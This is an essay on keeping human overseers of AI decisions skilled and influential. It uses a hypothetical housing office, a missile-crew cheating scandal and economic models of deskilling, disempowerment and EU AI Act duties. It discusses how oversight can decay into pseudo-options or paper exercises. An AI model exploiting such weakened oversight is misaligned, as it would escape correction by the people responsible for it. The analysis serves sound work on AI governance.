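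Leaders demanded zero mistakes even in paperwork, and one person's bad day could make a whole unit fail an inspection. In 2013, one missile wing spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and similar exercises. The reviewers concluded that trying to eliminate every small error made the mission riskier because it took time and attention away from the work that mattered. The Air Force's own investigation found that fear of failure kept people from identifying and correcting their weaknesses.

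**Career value.** Missile officers worked hard partly to escape crew duty. Those who became instructors went from eight shifts a month in the launch centers to two. Bomber pilots, by contrast, had a reason to want more time in the air, since a B-52 copilot needed 600 flying hours to become an aircraft commander. Many missile officers also couldn't stay in the field after their first assignment and didn't know what they would do next. The reviewers recommended basing promotion on crew experience and guaranteeing departing officers one of three careers they had chosen.

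Believing the work was important did much to keep the missiles on alert, and the reviewers found people making personal sacrifices to do it. But that belief didn't stop people from cheating on the tests or make them want to stay on the crews.

The reviews can't show which pressure caused the cheating. They relied heavily on interviews, and investigators saw similar problems at the other missile bases but found no evidence of cheating there. The investigators might have missed it, though, since they discovered the cheating at Malmstrom only because a drug investigation led them to officers' phones. The Navy also had a cheating scandal at a nuclear training site, where a single exam could decide a sailor's career.

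The Air Force responded by making the tests pass-fail and no longer recording individual scores. That reduces the pressure, but the housing office needs detailed scores to detect a loss of skill. A separate testing team could keep those scores and tell managers only who had passed. If the office pays bonuses for catching seeded errors, it should pay them for errors caught in routine reviews, not for those caught in the quarterly tests.

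People also need to see reforms take effect. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) counted about 40 recommendations from the cheating investigation and more than 300 from a separate program to improve working conditions. But service members had told the outside reviewers that many key recommendations from earlier reviews had made little difference, so, like the tutors, they had reason to doubt that speaking up would change anything.

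### A week for one caseworker

The ten caseworkers at the larger housing office now spend all their time reviewing AI decisions, at 24 minutes each. A better week might look like this, though the hours are only a starting point:

| Work | Hours | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 20 | Checks 50 randomly assigned decisions, some with seeded errors |
| Investigation | 8 | Follows a suspected fault through many cases and proposes a correction |
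| Unaided practice | 5 | Decides whole cases and takes tests without the AI |
| Feedback on past interventions | 3 | Finds out what happened to earlier objections and studies missed errors |
| Discussion with colleagues | 2 | Compares hard cases and raises disagreements about the rules |
| Breaks and administration | 2 | Rests between review sessions and keeps records |
| **Total** | **40** | |

With this weekly schedule, each caseworker would review 2,500 decisions a year instead of 5,000, so the office would need 20 caseworkers rather than ten to review the same number. Or it could keep ten and stop reviewing the decisions where people catch the fewest serious errors. The practice time matches the schedule of about 250 hours a year set out earlier.

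Investigation gives caseworkers most of their influence. If the AI errs once in 1,000 decisions, each caseworker will see only two or three real errors a year during reviews. But if one of them notices that the AI counts students who have moved away as living with their parents, that caseworker could search for similar cases, show the pattern to the official responsible for the rules, and get a correction that protects hundreds of families. Caseworkers would choose some of these investigations themselves, which would give them freedom without letting them avoid dull reviews.

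The order of tasks in a week can change with the workload. After a morning of difficult files, a caseworker might discuss cases with a colleague instead of starting another batch. An investigation would be a better choice after a string of routine approvals. A supervisor can postpone an investigation during a busy week, but should not repeatedly use the hours set aside for practice for other work.

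In the feedback hours, caseworkers will often learn that their objections were mistaken. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a caseworker would wrongly flag two or three of the 50 decisions each week. The office should explain why the AI was right, and not repeat the mistake of the audit supervisors who marked staff down for reasonable suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

### Telling real influence from make-work

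Overseers have real influence if their objections can change what the AI or the office does. They can have this influence even if they lose some arguments or go a week with nothing to object to. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to affect the system. A stop button that would halt an entire service is a real option, even if a caseworker would rarely want to press it. A disconnected button and a comment box that nobody reads are pseudo-options.

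Caseworkers can test their influence in several ways:

- **Trace ten past objections.** Each should have led to a correction, a reasoned refusal or a date for a decision, with the name of the person responsible.
- **Use the stop button in a drill.** The AI should stop, and the office should be able to continue the urgent work without it.
- **Rerun old cases after a correction.** The AI should now decide them differently, without making new mistakes in similar cases.
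- **Ask who uses the results.** Someone should be able to name a decision that depends on the reviews, such as whether the AI may continue to handle income cases.

The last question also applies to seeded errors. Planting them is useful if the office acts on the scores, by retraining people or adding checks where detection is poor, but finding them is make-work if nobody looks at the scores. An office may have a good reason to delay using people's feedback, as the statistics lecturer did, but it should say so and set a date for deciding.

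Most objections to a very reliable AI will be wrong, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the office is ignoring its overseers. Caseworkers should look at the objections that an independent re-check has confirmed. If the AI's original decisions still stand in those cases, and nobody can explain why, the caseworkers have no real influence.

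## Securing money and legal duties for the role

The larger housing office needs 20 caseworkers to give each of them a reasonable workweek. If each costs $100,000 a year, an invented figure, the total is $2 million a year, or $40 for each of the 50,000 decisions they review. In a world that no longer needs human labor, their work would bring in no money, and in a typical year they would catch a few dozen errors at most. Funding for these jobs would therefore depend on someone valuing those catches enough to pay for them.

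### Whether human checking becomes more valuable

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking will become more valuable as AI spreads. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but the cost of a human check depends on people:

cost of a check = wage × time until the result is clear ÷ the checker's experience

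Suppose two people, with experience levels of 1 and 5, each earn $50 an hour, and either could check a decision whose results take ten hours to become clear. The check costs $500 if the first person does it and $100 if the second does. An organization that values the check at $200 would hire only the second person. If experienced people retire and nobody replaces them, checks like this are no longer worth paying for.

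Catalini and colleagues expect income to shift toward people who can certify AI's work and accept liability when it fails. They contrast this with a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually does every task that growth depends on. In that model, total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labor's share of income approaches zero.

The two models differ on whether AI can take over the checking. Catalini and colleagues think AI checkers will share the blind spots of the AI they check. The studies of correlated errors support that concern, but Anthropic's permission experiment showed that people may add very little to an automated checker. Independent checks could therefore become scarce and valuable, but employers still might not pay people to do them.

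Firms may pay for too few human checks, even if the checks are valuable, because a firm that skips them keeps the savings while customers and the public bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also describe two ways in which the supply of checkers could shrink.

The first is the loss of junior work. In the model, people gain experience from education and practice together:

new experience = δ × education^γ × practice^(1−γ)

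Here δ sets the overall rate of learning, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the skill comes from theory. People also lose a fixed share of their experience each year. If γ is 0.5, cutting practice to a quarter halves the new experience people gain. With no practice they gain none, however long they study. If an hour in a simulator counts for half an hour on the job, replacing all work with simulators hour for hour cuts new experience by about 29% at the same γ. In the long run, the total stock of experience falls by the same proportion.

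As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assisted workers. These findings fit the argument, but they don't show that fewer people will be able to check AI in ten years.

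The second is what Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". When experts correct an AI, their corrections become training data that helps it work without them. An expert who refuses gains little, because someone else can sell the same knowledge. Better AI is good for the families it makes decisions about, but an office that trains its AI on caseworkers' corrections may also weaken the case for paying caseworkers.

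### Why employers may keep too little skill

A firm has its own reason to keep people in practice, since it may need them when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm's choice, over two periods, of whether to keep a worker involved. Doing so lowers output now, because the AI does the job better, but preserves the worker's skill for later.

In the model, people learn by working with the AI and by taking over when it fails, so a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to learn. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's examples, a firm whose AI fails 45% of the time must route 57% of the work through people to keep their skill steady. That share rises to 86% if the AI fails 10% of the time and to 98% if it fails 1% of the time. As the AI becomes more reliable, human skill becomes more expensive to keep, even though the firm has less need for it. The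 model leaves out simulators and other practice separate from the work, which could cost much less.

Workers' freedom to change jobs also affects whose skills a firm invests in. If workers can't leave, the firm concentrates on the least skilled, because it can bring them up to a useful level most cheaply. If they can leave, and all firms pay the same market wage, firms also compete by offering work that builds skill, which can shift their investment toward the most skilled of the workers who are still less capable than the AI.

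But workers take their skill with them when they change jobs. If they care little about what a job teaches, this makes firms invest less in skill, because a rival may get the benefit. In one example, a firm that keeps its workers fully involved earns 7.47 per worker, while an otherwise identical rival that does nothing to build skill earns 7.73.

Some firms do invest in their workers' skills. According to a Boston Consulting Group report cited in the paper, Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. About half of business leaders in the same report said they already saw deskilling. If human labor lost its value everywhere, however, firms would no longer need to attract workers by teaching them. Their only remaining reason to teach would be to have people to fall back on if AI fails, and that need shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

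An organization that bears only part of the harm from its errors has even less reason to invest. Suppose 60% of the families who wrongly lose a benefit find out and make a claim, and those families recover half of what the mistake cost them. The housing office then bears 30% of the harm.

Gan and Gan simulated an organization in that position, using the middle of their three checkers. It keeps a skill level of 0.57, compared with 2.46 if it bore all the harm. When the checker fails, the organization's people catch 23% of errors instead of 50%. An organization that bore less than about 3.4% of the harm would never invest in skill.

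All three arguments come from theoretical models that haven't been tested in the field. They give reasons to expect too little investment, but they can't show how large the shortfall would be in a real office.

### Whether governments would still care

The government could make up the shortfall, but it may also lose interest in doing so. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens' education and welfare because their revenue comes from oil rather than productive citizens. Drago and Laine fear that states and companies earning their income from AI would likewise have little reason to invest in people.

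*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, their influence could shrink without any AI seizing power. The losses could reinforce one another, for example if companies used their AI profits to lobby for weaker rules.

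Overseers would be an easy target for cuts. They need money, information and the power to stop systems that earn a great deal, and the public may not notice for years if that power weakens.

These arguments rest on history and incentives rather than measurements, and there are several replies to them. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work but vote. Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still invests heavily in its citizens. Courts could refuse to uphold decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. Owners may also want human checks, just as shareholders want auditors because they can't watch managers themselves.

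It is unclear how much protection these groups would provide. Voters lose some of their leverage when they can't strike or withhold taxes. People may also settle for the appearance of oversight, because they can see that an office has a caseworker but not whether the caseworker can find an error. If Drago and Laine are right, people should secure funding and legal duties while governments and companies still depend on human labor.

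### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act already contains duties of this kind. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Who it covers | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
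| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |

Lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring had been due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, attributes the heavy compliance burden partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

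The earlier date covers access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It would probably apply to a European housing office that uses AI to decide benefits, though a grace period for some existing systems could give that office more time.

The same regulation weakened Article 4. Organizations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The stated reason for the change is the burden on smaller businesses. AI literacy is also a different skill from checking. A caseworker might understand how AI systems fail and still be unable to judge who lives in a home.

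The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change. Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces in full, requires competent overseers but leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. It also doesn't specify how to verify that they could cope while an automated checker was down.

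An overseer who was competent in 2027 may no longer be competent in 2032. Article 26 requires the office to assign people who have the necessary competence, so one could argue that the office would then have to retrain or replace that person. But the article doesn't require a test or a minimum amount of practice, so the office and the regulator might not know that the overseer is no longer competent.

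Article 27 is a partial remedy. Before public bodies deploy most kinds of high-risk AI, they must assess its effect on people's rights and describe how people will oversee it. They must update the assessment when the facts change. The housing office could include its practice schedule and latest detection scores in its assessment. The article doesn't explicitly require this, but a regulator could encourage it.

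American rules set minimum practice requirements for particular jobs, such as reactor operator and airline pilot. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework applies more broadly, to organizations that use AI, but it is voluntary. It covers staff proficiency, training and evaluation, but Gan and Gan had to link these to how much skill people need in an outage and how long that skill has to last.

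### Five ways to require or fund oversight

Each of these instruments addresses a different part of the problem, but an organization could formally comply with any of them while its overseers' skill declined.

| Instrument | What it would change | How it could become a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The organization bears more of the harm from missed errors | An employee signs for decisions nobody can check, and takes the blame |
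| Practice floor | Every organization has to keep some skill, whatever its incentives | Staff record hours or approvals without deciding any cases themselves |
| Levy on AI use | Funding grows as AI does more work | The money pays for courses and certificates that nobody tests |
| Public reserve | Skilled people exist even if no employer wants them | The reserve becomes a list of people who haven't practiced for years |
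| Service for a basic income | Many more people are available | People click "approve" until they have served their hours |

**Liability** works only if victims discover the harm. If 60% of families make a claim, each award would have to be about 1.7 times the harm for the office to pay for all the harm it caused. Catalini and colleagues propose compulsory insurance or financial guarantees that grow with the scale of an AI's use and the harm it could do. Insurers could then charge less to organizations whose people pass detection tests. But insurers need standard incident reports and records of what the AI did to set prices. Catalini and colleagues also acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks.

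Full liability also doesn't guarantee that an organization will keep a reserve of skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the best checker was liable for all the harm it caused and still kept almost no skill.

**A practice floor** addresses this directly. It also reduces free-riding, since a firm can no longer leave all the training to its rivals. But the organizations that need a floor most have the strongest reason to evade it. With the best checker, a requirement to catch at least half of errors in any outage adds 0.106 per period to the costs of an organization that bears all the harm and 0.190 to those of one that bears 30%, because the second gets less benefit from the skill it has to pay for. Regulators should therefore set the floor as a score on an independent test and treat hours of practice only as a means of reaching it.

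**A levy** raises money but doesn't by itself give anyone skills. Britain charges large employers an apprenticeship levy based on their payroll, but a payroll levy would raise less as AI replaced staff. A levy could instead be charged on each action an AI takes. If the housing office's AI took five million actions a year, a charge of 40 cents each would cover the $2 million for caseworkers. But the office could halve the bill by combining every two actions into one. A charge on computing power or revenue might be harder to avoid.

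A levy also gives overseers a reason not to stop the AI, because their funding would fall whenever they did. The government could avoid this by setting their budget for several years in advance and keeping a reserve to cover suspensions. It would also have to protect the money from other uses, because a state that came to depend on the levy for general spending would be in the position Drago and Laine fear.

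**A public reserve** would pay people to stay skilled even if no employer needed them. Catalini and colleagues suggest keeping these experts in practice with simulated emergencies. They note that governments already subsidize training in aviation, medicine and defense.

Cities could save money by sharing a reserve of caseworkers. Suppose 20 cities each need two extra caseworkers when their AI is down, and each system is down 5% of the time. If the outages are independent, six reservists are enough about 98% of the time. But if all 20 cities use the same AI, a single fault could require 40 reservists at once. The reserve's size should therefore depend on how many cities share a supplier. Unannounced call-ups with a scored test would show whether reservists can still do the work.

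**Service tied to a basic income** would provide plenty of hours but little skill. If 100,000 adults each owed 40 hours a year, they would supply four million hours, far more than the housing office could use. But each person would serve less than a sixth of the 253 hours of practice scheduled for each caseworker. A smaller group serving for a full year would be more useful. They would spend about a third of a 2,000-hour year learning from 325 practice cases, at two hours each, and could review cases for much of the rest.

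This instrument also creates a conflict of interest. Someone who could lose their whole income for poor service might hesitate to object to the government's own AI. An independent body should therefore judge the service, and a person's income should never depend on how often they approve the AI's decisions. People with private wealth could decline both the income and the duty, so most overseers would be people who couldn't afford to refuse. The program would also need exemptions for illness and caring duties, which would make the income less universal.

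### Making the AI's use depend on its overseers

A government can also require anyone using the AI to have competent overseers. Nuclear plants pay for licensed operators partly because the law doesn't let them run without them. If a city could use AI for benefit decisions only while its caseworkers passed an independent test, the caseworkers would still bring in no money directly, but the city would lose the AI's savings without them. If those savings were $10 million a year, the city would have good reason to spend $2 million on overseers.

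The condition would create pressure to lower the pass mark, particularly when many offices were close to failing. It would also be hard to enforce through suspension alone, because an office that failed would have to hand the AI's cases to caseworkers who had just shown they couldn't judge them. The regulator would need milder steps first, such as barring the AI from new kinds of decisions, continuing families' payments while their cases were in doubt, and sending in reservists until the caseworkers passed.
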